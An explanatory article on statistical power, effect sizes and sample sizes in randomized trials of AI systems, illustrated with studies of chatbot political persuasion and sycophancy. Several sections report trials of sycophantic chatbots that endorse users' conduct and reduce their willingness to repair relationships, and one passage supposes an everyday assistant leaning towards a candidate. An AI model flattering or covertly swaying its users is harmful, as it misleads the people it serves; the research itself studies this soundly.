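# Statistical power, small effects and differences between people in randomized trials of AI systems

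## What does a randomized trial of an AI system measure?

In a randomized trial of an AI system, researchers use chance to decide who talks with the system and who does something else, then compare how the two groups think or act afterwards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes 33 standards for such trials, contrasts them with benchmarks, where researchers score a model's answers against a fixed test set and no user takes part. The trials vary widely in size. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists about 16 studies in fields such as biological risk, medicine and software engineering. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants, the largest nearly 5,000, and the median was 110. In political persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg,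 Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people. Size matters because many of the differences that interest researchers are only a few percentage points, and in a small trial chance alone can produce a gap that large.

In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit 1,000 adults and ask each to rate a policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). A computer picks 500 at random to chat with an AI system instructed to argue for the policy (the treatment condition). The other 500 chat with the same system about recycling (the control condition). Then everyone rates the policy again. Both groups average 50 before the chat. Afterwards, the treatment group averages 57 and the control group averages 51.

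The average treatment effect is the mean outcome of the people assigned to the AI condition minus the mean outcome of those assigned to the control condition. Here the persuasive-chat group rose by 7 points and the control group rose by 1, so the estimate is 6 points. Nobody argued for anything in the control group, but people answer a little differently when asked the same question twice.

Researchers do not always make that subtraction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, report that a chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points in their control group. The trial tested warning labels, so the control group also talked with a persuasive chatbot, but saw no label. The 12.6 points are the change from before to after the conversation, with no neutral chat for comparison.

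The meaning of the effect therefore depends on what the control group does. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used a design close to the invented trial, with neutral chats about topics such as fluoride and antibiotics. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants chatted about travel. Half of the policy topics in that study concerned chatbots themselves, so just using one might have changed people's views. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, showed their control group an unrelated video. With a video as the control, the estimate includes any effect that chatting with an AI has regardless of its arguments, most of which a neutral chat would remove.

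### Why randomization supports a claim about the average

Each participant has two possible second ratings, one that she would give after the persuasive chat and one that she would give after the neutral chat. Statisticians call them potential outcomes. Her own effect is the difference between the two. For four invented participants the full picture might look like this:

| Participant | Rating after neutral chat | Rating after persuasive chat | Own effect |
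|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Ben | 44 | 64 | +20 |
| Carla | 55 | 61 | +6 |
| Dev | 75 | 73 | −2 |
| Mean | 51 | 57 | +6 |

Researchers never see such a table. If Ben is randomly assigned to the persuasive chat, they observe the 64 but not the 44 he would have given after the neutral chat. His first rating can't replace the missing one, because his rating might have changed after a neutral chat too. Researchers therefore can't fill in the last column for any participant in this kind of trial.

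The trial can estimate the averages in the bottom row. Chance alone decided who had which chat, so the 500 people in the neutral-chat group are a random sample of all 1,000, and their mean estimates what everyone would have averaged after a neutral chat. The same is true of the other 500 and the persuasive chat. If people had picked their own chat, those already warming to the policy might have chosen the persuasive one, and the difference between the two means would combine the effect of the chat with a difference between kinds of people. An average effect of 6 points is consistent with everyone moving by 6, but also with most people not moving at all. How far a trial can distinguish these cases is a much harder question.

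*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) sets out four assumptions behind the causal claim. Random assignment ensures that assignment is unrelated to people's potential outcomes and that every condition has some chance of occurring. The other two assumptions depend on how the trial is run. Each condition must be one well-defined thing, and one person's assignment must not affect another person's outcome. Both are harder to meet with AI systems. Specialists interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described models that changed during a study and control participants who could easily open a chatbot themselves. If they did, the measured difference would shrink.

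People quitting after assignment can also make the groups less comparable if one kind of chat drives away a particular kind of person. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some evidence that the losses differed between conditions. The key results held when they filled in each missing second rating with that person's first rating.

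Randomizing which chatbot people get does not randomize the conversations they have, because people shape those conversations themselves. Fresh and Shin imagine a trial that assigns people to a civil or a rude chatbot. A therapist who gets the rude one may calm it down, while an internet troll trades insults with it. The trial identifies the effect of being assigned to a chatbot, together with whatever conversation followed. If people who had longer or angrier conversations changed their minds more, that is a correlation, and randomizing the chatbot does not show that the length or anger of the conversation caused the change.

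### Separating an effect from chance

Ratings differ widely between people. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of one person's rating from the mean, measures this spread. Suppose it is 25 points in the example, close to what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recorded (about 26 before the chat and 27 after). Most of that spread comes from people's disagreements about policies, and it does not show how much the effect of a chat varies between people.

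With so much spread, another random split of the same 1,000 people would have given a somewhat different estimate, perhaps 4.8 or 7.5. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance in who took part and who got which chat. In the example, it is about 1.6 points for a plain comparison of second ratings, though researchers usually adjust for the first rating as well, which makes it smaller. The standard error also shrinks as the trial grows, while the standard deviation stays near 25.

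The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 2.9 to 9.1 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and all the assumptions held, 95% of their intervals would contain the true effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes the procedure, and that any single interval either contains the true value or does not. In practice, effects near 6 points fit the data well, while effects of 1 or 12 points fit badly.

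To test for statistical significance, researchers assume that the true effect is zero and calculate how often chance would produce an estimate at least as far from zero as theirs. That probability is the P value. If it is at or below a cut-off, usually 0.05, they call the result statistically significant. In the example, an estimate must be more than 3.1 points from zero to be significant, and the estimate of 6 points is well beyond that. The P value is not the probability that the chat has no effect, because the calculation assumes no effect from the start. Even trained people often make this error. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of students, researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, and found misreadings of this sort in every group.

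If the chat has no effect but the estimate happens to be 3.5 points, the researchers have a false positive. If the chat moves people by 2 points and the estimate is 2.4, they have a false negative, because 2.4 is below the cut-off for significance. Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists, so a trial's power depends on the effect size considered. The example trial has about 97% power if the true effect is 6 points and about 25% if it is 2. The minimum detectable effect is the true effect at which power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%, and here it is about 4.4 points. Smaller effects can still produce significant results, but less reliably.

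Greenland and colleagues calculate that even if two trials each have 80% power and the effect is real, both will have significant results at most 64% of the time. About one time in three, only one trial will have a significant result, and readers will think the trials conflict.

Both percentages are conventions. The British statistician Ronald Fisher wrote in 1929 that a one-in-twenty level was "arbitrary, but convenient" (quoted in the 2023 blog post *on the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing*). *On the origins of the .05 level of statistical significance* traces the convention to rules from around 1900 that Fisher adopted and restated. Lytsy and colleagues recount that Fisher at first used the 5% level to mark results that deserved further attention. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule, fixed in advance, that would limit errors over many uses. Modern practice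 blends the two approaches.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the 80% figure later, in the 1960s, as a default. He reasoned that a false positive is about four times as serious as a false negative, so a 5% risk of a false positive could go with a 20% risk of a false negative.

Some researchers choose differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the significance cut-off at 0.005 for novel causal claims. In the example trial, that would raise the smallest statistically significant difference from 3.1 points to 4.4, and the trial would miss a true effect of 4.4 points half the time. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr planned for 97.8% power rather than 80% on their main comparisons, assuming an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

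### Against a control, between systems, between groups of people

A trial can also compare two AI systems with each other. Suppose the researchers add a third group of 500 people, who hear the case for the policy from a second AI model and end at an average of 59. The second model has an effect of 8 points against the control, and the first has an effect of 6. The difference between the models is 2 points, which is 59 minus 57, so it doesn't depend on the neutral-chat group. The standard error is again 1.6, so the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 5. Both models clearly persuade people, but the interval includes zero, so the trial doesn't show which is more persuasive.

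Real differences between models can be this small. In one of the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with almost 20,000 people, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points on the slider compared with the control, and its GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5. The difference of about 1.3 points was statistically significant (P = 0.004).

A published correction shows how easily the two comparisons can be confused. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4, and some of the opponents received personal data about the participant. Compared with the human baseline, GPT-4 raised the odds of agreement by a significant 81% with personal data and by a non-significant 22% without it. Testing whether the data made GPT-4 more persuasive requires comparing the two GPT-4 conditions directly.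 The original article reported a significant difference between them (P = 0.04), but the calculation contained an error. The corrected comparison, in *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), gives 49% higher odds with the data, with an interval from −3% to +128% and P = 0.07. GPT-4 with personal data was still more persuasive than the human opponents, but it is unclear whether the data helped.

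Comparing an effect between groups of people takes one more subtraction. Suppose the persuasive chat in the example moves people under 45 by 8 points and older people by 4. The 4-point difference between these effects is called an interaction. It doesn't measure which age group likes the policy more. If older people rated the policy 20 points higher in both conditions, the interaction would be zero. An interaction is also harder to measure than the overall effect. With half the participants in each age group, its standard error is about 3.2 points, twice as large. Because the trial randomly assigned the chat but not age, the interaction can show that the effect is larger in one age group, but not that age is the reason.

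In the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 points among those who disagreed with the policy position at the start. The overall average includes the people who disagreed, so the average effect on them must have been more than 5.8 points larger than the effect on everyone else.

### Four scales for one result

Suppose the researchers finish by offering everyone a petition in favour of the policy, and 20% of the neutral-chat group sign it against 30% of the persuasive-chat group. There are now several correct ways to state what the same chat did to the same people:

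| Scale | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference on the slider | 57 − 51 | 6 points |
| Standardized difference | 6 ÷ 25 | 0.24 standard deviations |
| Difference in the share who act | 30% − 20% | 10 percentage points |
| Odds ratio | (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) | 1.71, or 71% higher odds |

The 71% is an increase in odds, which are the share of people who act divided by the share who do not. How many more people act depends on the rate in the control group. An odds ratio of 1.71 would raise a 2% signing rate to 3.4%, and a 50% rate to 63%. The 81% reported by Salvi and colleagues is also an increase in odds. A simpler analysis of the same debates found an advantage over human opponents of 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

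Standardized differences depend on the sample. In a group whose ratings have a standard deviation of 15, the same 6 points would be a standardized difference of 0.40. A given change on the slider also doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the share of people who sign. Everyone could move from 40 to 46 without any more people signing, and a chat could prompt people who already support a policy to sign without changing their opinion.

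In the second of their two petition trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive chats raised signing by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations. Across versions of the chat, changes in opinion were only weakly correlated with increases in signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second, though both estimates are rough with so few conditions. In exploratory analyses, opinion changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

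## How large are the effects, and when does a small one matter?

A single conversation with a chatbot that argues for something often moves people by 5 to 20 points compared with a control group that heard no argument. The difference in effect between two versions of the chatbot is usually a few points or less, as is the effect that remains a month later. The common claim that AI has only small effects on people is therefore accurate for differences between versions and for lasting effects, but not for the immediate effect of a conversation.

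### A conversation against a control

Most of the evidence on opinions comes from paid online surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) recruited UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025 and asked them to use a 0-to-100 scale to rate political statements drawn from 707 issues. One of 19 models then argued for a position for up to ten turns, and participants rated the statement again. They could stop after two turns without losing pay, but the average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

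The average effect of 9.4 points includes weak models and poor prompts as well as strong ones. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They chose the combination using one part of the data and measured its effect in another, so that chance results in the first part would not inflate the estimate.

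*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI's effect with that of people using the same chat window. Compared with a neutral chat, random members of the public moved others by 4.7 points on the slider, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, which puts the AI's effect at about 13 points.

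In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to participants that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The share who supported this policy was about 13 percentage points higher than in a group that watched an unrelated video. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case had about the same effect. The researchers had picked that video because it had worked unusually well in an earlier study.

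Views of presidential candidates moved less, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) puts the average effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale.

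When the chats were about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. Reports differ on how far the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters. Waldron (2026) gives 1.51 points in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, while Czarnek gives 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

The same team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles shortly before their 2025 elections. Waldron reports that chatbots moved opposition voters there by about 10 points. The effect also reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Americans' views of Trump may have been harder to change because they had been hearing about him for years, but this is a guess, since nobody randomized the country or the topic.

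Other trials have found smaller effects. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, persuasive messages and chats moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4% of the scale's length in two experiments, one of them about immigration.

Chatbots can also change what people do. In the 2026 petition trials, Hackenburg and colleagues counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates. Persuasive chats raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial, which had 8,000 responses, and by 19.7 points in the second, which had 9,950.

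The chats had less effect on giving money. In the first trial, people gave the organization behind the petition £0.08 more of a bonus they had received, an increase of 4.9 percentage points in the share donated. In the second, the share of people who chose that organization over another charity rose by 6.1 points. The chats had a larger effect, 11.3 points, on whether people stayed with the organization when they could switch their donation elsewhere, but staying cost them nothing. The effect on a tedious clicking task that raised money was only 2.3 clicks out of a possible 100, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

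How impressive these effects are depends on how well other campaign methods work. Vargiu and Nai estimate from field experiments that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift towards Harris as roughly four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. In both comparisons, the ads and the chatbots were tested in different studies.

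Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with campaign ads in the same trial. They randomly assigned 5,267 people to a chat with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a real campaign ad of 30 to 60 seconds, or a control. The topic was immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage. The ads and the chatbot raised the share of supporters by practically the same amount, and the ads did slightly better on the five-point opinion scale. Some of the apparent gap between chatbots and advertising may therefore reflect the difference between surveys, where people are paid for their attention, and real campaigns. Opinions on policies may also be easier to change than opinions on candidates, whatever the source of persuasion.

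### One version of the AI against another

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what each change to the AI added to its effect:

| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion (points on the slider) |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5, compared with a 200-word message it wrote | 3.60 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o, compared with a 200-word message it wrote | 2.94 |
| Open-source models: a second model picks the most promising of several replies | 2.32 |
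| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Commercial models: a second model picks the reply | 0.63 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The figure for computing power comes from a trend line across models that also differed in other ways. The other figures come from comparing conditions that the researchers assigned at random.

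The last row is relevant to the widespread fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring arguments to each of them. The researchers tried three methods. The simplest put the participant's first rating and written reasons into the model's instructions, and the other two also involved training on details such as age, gender and party. The average gain has a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Personalization apparently has an effect, but researchers needed tens of thousands of conversations to detect it. In a trial with 900 people, like the GPT-4 debates by Salvi and colleagues, a gain that small would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

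Results from smaller trials can differ from those at the top of the table for the same reason. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no detectable advantage for conversation over a single generic message, but the whole effect in those experiments was at most 4% of the scale. If conversation made the AI 50% more persuasive, as it did for GPT-4.5, the advantage would have been only one or two percentage points, so the null result is weak evidence against an advantage of that size.

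The differences in effect between persuasive chatbots are small mainly because the chatbots have so much in common. They all give informed and consistently patient replies to what the person writes. In the second petition trial, Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies, such as appealing to emotion or helping people plan when they would act. The weakest raised signing by 16.2 percentage points and the strongest by 23.7, so a campaign that used the weakest would still have got more than two thirds of the strongest one's effect.

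The gap grows when researchers take away something central. In the study with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before each one, as the debaters did. It lost 4.2 points, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. In Poland, a chatbot that could not cite facts lost 78% of its effect, according to Science in Poland.

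Chatbots that flatter people are another exception, and most of the large trials outside politics are about them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic version, which endorsed what they had done, and half got one that didn't. Afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7, the sycophantic group rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. On a scale from 0 to 100, those differences would be about 17 and 8 points.

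Several features of the study help explain the size of the effects. Participants answered questions about a conflict immediately after discussing it. A chatbot that withholds approval may also push people the other way, in which case the difference combines the effects of flattery and criticism. The effects were about twice as large or more in a companion experiment, where 804 people read about an invented conflict and a chatbot's response to it. People seem harder to sway about their own lives than about a stranger's, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

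*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed. The main trial had 1,364 people, and those in the AI groups discussed personal matters with their chatbot every other day for three weeks. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for people with the neutral one. That difference is 0.20 standard deviations, or about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers found no difference in how much time people spent with others (0.03 standard deviations) or in intellectual humility (0.01).

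Ibrahim and colleagues' trial compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, so its small effects are effects of flattery and can't show how using a chatbot at all affects people's wellbeing. That effect could be larger or smaller, or have the opposite sign. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that few studies compare chatbot use with abstaining. One study that addresses the question is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), whose title states its result.

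### What is left after a month

In the first of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month. A conversation with GPT-4o had moved people by about 10 points, and between 36% and 42% of that effect, or roughly 4 points, remained. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on American voters persisted for a month, which would be about 1 point.

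Percentages like these can depend on how the outcome is measured. Five weeks after the chats about college tuition, Chen and colleagues surveyed 3,412 of their 5,198 participants again. The effect on the share of people supporting the policy had fallen from 13 percentage points to 5, so about 40% of it remained. On an index that averaged three related questions, each on a five-point scale, the effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206, so 57% remained.

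The effect of the same conversations thus shrank by more than half on one measure and by less than half on the other, possibly because a yes-or-no measure counts only people who cross the line into support. Someone who moved from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" and then drifted halfway back may no longer count, even though part of the change remains.

The effect of the teacher's video faded at the same rate as the AI's, with 56% left on the index, so the decay isn't peculiar to AI. The decay may also slow in later months, so with only two measurements, researchers can't tell whether the remaining 4 points will fade to zero or last.

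All of this concerns a single conversation, but some people use chatbots every day. Repeated use could renew an effect as fast as it fades, or people could get used to it. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot's advantage as a source of advice appeared early and lasted throughout, while people felt more and more understood by it. Because people kept using the chatbot during the trial, it doesn't show what would happen after they stopped. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a design that can separate the effects of repeated use from the lasting effects of a single chat. One trial assigned 2,028 UK adults to short chats every weekday for four weeks, and another gave 1,506 people a single chat and questioned them again a month later.

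### From a conversation to an election

A 5-point effect on the people in a trial is not a 5-point effect on a country. To get from one to the other, researchers multiply:

*share of all voters moved = effect on those who talk × share of voters who talk × share of the effect that lasts*

The effect has to be a change in the share of people who would vote a certain way, not a number of points on a slider.

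Suppose that a million people vote in an election between two candidates, and that candidate A would lose to candidate B by half a percentage point, or 5,000 votes, without a chatbot. A's campaign offers voters a chatbot that, on balance, persuades 5% of the people who talk with it to switch from B to A, and 40% of that effect lasts until election day. If one voter in ten talks with it, A gains 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.002 of the electorate, or 2,000 voters. Each switch adds a vote for A and removes one from B, so the margin changes by 4,000 votes and A still loses by 1,000. If 15% of voters had talked with the chatbot, A would have won by 1,000.

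The calculation so far assumes that a chatbot works as well in a real campaign as in a paid survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, and the range was 1% to 60%. The question was about video ads that viewers can't skip, so the answers are only a rough guide to chatbots, but using them is better than assuming 100%. The share of voters who would talk to a chatbot is just as uncertain. When the researchers advertised one through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered $1 for a chat, 8,253 people saw the ad and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

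With the same million voters, the same 5% effect and the same decay, the result depends almost entirely on those two numbers:

| Share of voters who talk | Share of the survey effect that survives in a campaign | Voters moved | Change in A's 5,000-vote deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 100% | 180 | 360 |
| 10% | 1% | 20 | 40 |
| 10% | 14% | 280 | 560 |
| 10% | 60% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 10% | 100% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
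| 50% | 14% | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 50% | 60% | 6,000 | 12,000 |

Only the result in the last row would change the winner, though 560 votes could decide a closer election. The usual trial contributes little to the answer. A very large trial could establish that the effect on those who talk is 5% rather than 4% or 6%, but that difference would change each result by only a fifth, while the experts' answers differ by a factor of 60.

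The same uncertainty affects the cost. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video. They assumed that 1% of the video's survey effect survives in the real world, the lowest of the experts' answers, but that all of the chatbot's does. They acknowledge that this could favor the chatbot. With the experts' median answer of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost to between about $340 and $530. The study therefore doesn't establish that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes. Its finding that chatbots are hard to scale is more robust. It estimates that showing the Meta ad to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, even if the whole survey effect survived in the real world.

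### Do small effects add up?

An intervention with a small effect can still influence many people if it reaches enough of them. Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs*, pooled 819 randomized experiments on advertising by 174 public health organizations on Facebook and Instagram. Each experiment randomized which users could see the ads, and some users later answered a survey question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The ads raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7%.

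Hardly any single experiment could have detected an effect of 0.55 percentage points. The average experiment had 1,861 responses. If half came from each group, the standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points, four times the size of the effect. Only 70 of the 819 results were significant at the 5% level, yet the pooled average is far too large to be due to chance. The campaigns reached 2.1 billion people and cost about $39 million. Multiplying the reach by 0.55% gives about 11.6 million people influenced, at a cost of $3.41 each.

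These experiments settle two of the steps that are uncertain for chatbots. The organizations paid for the ads and knew how many people they reached, and the effect comes from ads that people scrolled past in everyday life, not from a paid survey. But "influenced" here means giving a different answer to one question. The ads had their largest effect, 1.23 percentage points, on knowledge, such as how to get a vaccine. The researchers found no significant average effect on willingness to get vaccinated, the outcome closest to what the organizations wanted. If the ads changed answers without changing decisions, the benefit was not large, even with 11.6 million people influenced.

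Unlike ads, persuasive chatbots need people to take part. David Rand, a senior author on both the voter study and the 2025 experiments, makes the same point, according to Waldron, who calls getting people to engage "a high bar to clear". Hackenburg and colleagues add in the 2025 paper that the most persuasive conversations, which are long and full of facts, may also be the hardest to get people to have. Even people who respond to an ad may be less receptive than survey participants. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, the people they had recruited through a survey platform were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those who came from Meta.

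Vargiu and Nai note that real voters hear many contrasting messages and can ignore any source they like. If a rival campaign runs an equally good chatbot with equal reach, the two effects roughly cancel, however large each is when measured against a neutral control. Opponents can also attack the chatbot's credibility. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT persuaded them less when the researchers had first cast doubt on its political neutrality.

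These replies are strong when a campaign has to recruit its audience, but much weaker when the audience is already there. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If one of those chatbots leaned slightly towards candidate A, nobody would have to advertise it. Suppose half of the million voters use it, and the lean causes a net 0.5% of them to switch from B to A. Those 2,500 people would erase the 5,000-vote deficit, because each switch narrows the gap by two votes. A rival's chatbot would cancel the effect only if it leaned the other way and had as many users. The trials don't show that such a lean exists or how large its effect would be, because their chatbots were instructed to persuade, and an ordinary assistant is not.

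Small differences between versions of a chatbot matter because a developer can change its behavior for every user at once. A loss of 3 points in social satisfaction, as in the trial of sycophantic chatbots, would be hard for any one user to notice, but it could affect everyone who uses the product for advice. Competition may not correct the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to keep talking with the sycophantic one.

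## How many participants does a trial need?

A trial needs about 100 people per condition to detect a 10-point effect on an opinion slider, and about 10,000 to detect a 1-point effect. Good design can cut these numbers by almost two thirds. If most people ignore the AI that researchers offer them, the numbers can grow thirtyfold.

### The formula

Suppose a trial has two conditions with n people in each, and the ratings in each condition have a standard deviation of σ. Their variance is the square of that, σ², and the variance of each condition's mean is σ²/n. The estimated effect is the difference between the two means, so its variance is the sum of theirs, 2σ²/n, and its standard error is the square root of that sum. With 500 people per condition and a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is √(2 × 625 ÷ 500), or about 1.6 points, as in the example trial.

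To be statistically significant at the 5% level, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all estimates would fall short by chance, and power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. The two numbers add up to 2.80:

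*effect = 2.80 × √(2σ² ÷ n)*

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the standard formula:

*participants per condition = 15.7 × σ² ÷ effect²*

*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) rounds the multiplier of 15.7 to 16 as a rule of thumb. The multiplier is 21.0 for 90% power, and 26.6 for 80% power with the stricter significance cut-off of 0.005.

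Researchers have to guess the standard deviation before they have any data. The table uses the 25 points of the running example and the 27 points that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recorded after their chats:

| True effect (points on the slider) | Participants per condition, standard deviation 25 | Participants per condition, standard deviation 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 | 114 |
| 5 | 392 | 458 |
| 3 | 1,090 | 1,270 |
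| 2 | 2,450 | 2,860 |
| 1 | 9,810 | 11,440 |

An error of 2 points in the standard deviation changes the required number of participants by about 17%. The effect size matters far more, because halving it quadruples the number required. By this formula, detecting the 1.3-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would take about 5,800 people per model, while detecting either model's 10- or 12-point advantage over a control would take fewer than 100.

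The same is true of a trial in which DiGiuseppe and Robison warned some people that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Without a warning, the chat reduced agreement with an economic misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it reduced agreement by 0.86 points. Their figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.43, so detecting the 0.34-point difference between these reductions takes about 280 people per condition, while detecting a 1.20-point difference would take 22. The trial had roughly 540 people per condition.

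Researchers also have to choose the effect size in advance. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research center that runs trials of anti-poverty programs, suggests using the smallest effect that would matter in practice and warns that estimates from published studies are usually optimistic. Researchers often fall back on Jacob Cohen's benchmark for a "small" effect, 0.2 standard deviations, which is 5 points on the example slider. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, instructing the AI to argue with facts added 2.3 points, and personalization added 0.4. A trial designed to detect Cohen's small effect, with 392 people per condition, would probably miss differences this small.

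Yes-or-no outcomes usually take more people. If a share p of people sign a petition, the variance is p × (1 − p), and the formula becomes:

*participants per condition = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Detecting a rise from 30% to 33% takes about 3,760 people per condition, more than three times the 1,090 needed for a 3-point change on the slider. Each person contributes either a 0 or a 100, and at a rate of 30% these values have a standard deviation of 46 points. The variance is smaller when an action is rare, so detecting a rise from 2% to 5% takes only about 585 people per condition.

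In their study with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, a 20-minute session would cost £4 per person. A two-condition trial that can detect a 3-point effect would cost about £8,700 in payments to participants, and one that can detect a 1-point effect would cost about £78,000.

### What reduces the number

Most of the spread in people's final ratings comes from disagreements they had before the chat. If researchers also ask for a rating beforehand, they can predict each person's second rating from the first and compare the conditions on the differences between the actual and predicted ratings. *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* (Borm, Fransen and Lemmens, 2007) shows that this multiplies the required number of participants by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two ratings. This is because the required number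 is proportional to the variance, and among people who gave the same first rating, the variance of the second is (1 − r²)σ².

With a correlation of 0.8, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Detecting a 3-point effect then takes 392 people per condition instead of 1,090, and detecting a 1-point effect takes about 3,530 instead of 9,810. For a trial with 500 people per condition, the minimum detectable effect falls from 4.4 points to 2.7.

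Subtracting each person's first rating from the second is more familiar than adjustment but works less well. Borm and colleagues give its multiplier as 2 − 2r. At a correlation of 0.8 that is 0.40, nearly as good as adjustment. At 0.5 it is 1, so subtraction doesn't reduce the number of participants needed, and below 0.5 researchers would do better to ignore the first rating. In a large trial, adjustment never does worse than ignoring it. For a planned arthritis trial with a correlation of 0.7, Borm and colleagues calculated that comparing final scores would take 126 patients, comparing changes would take 76, and adjusting would take 64.

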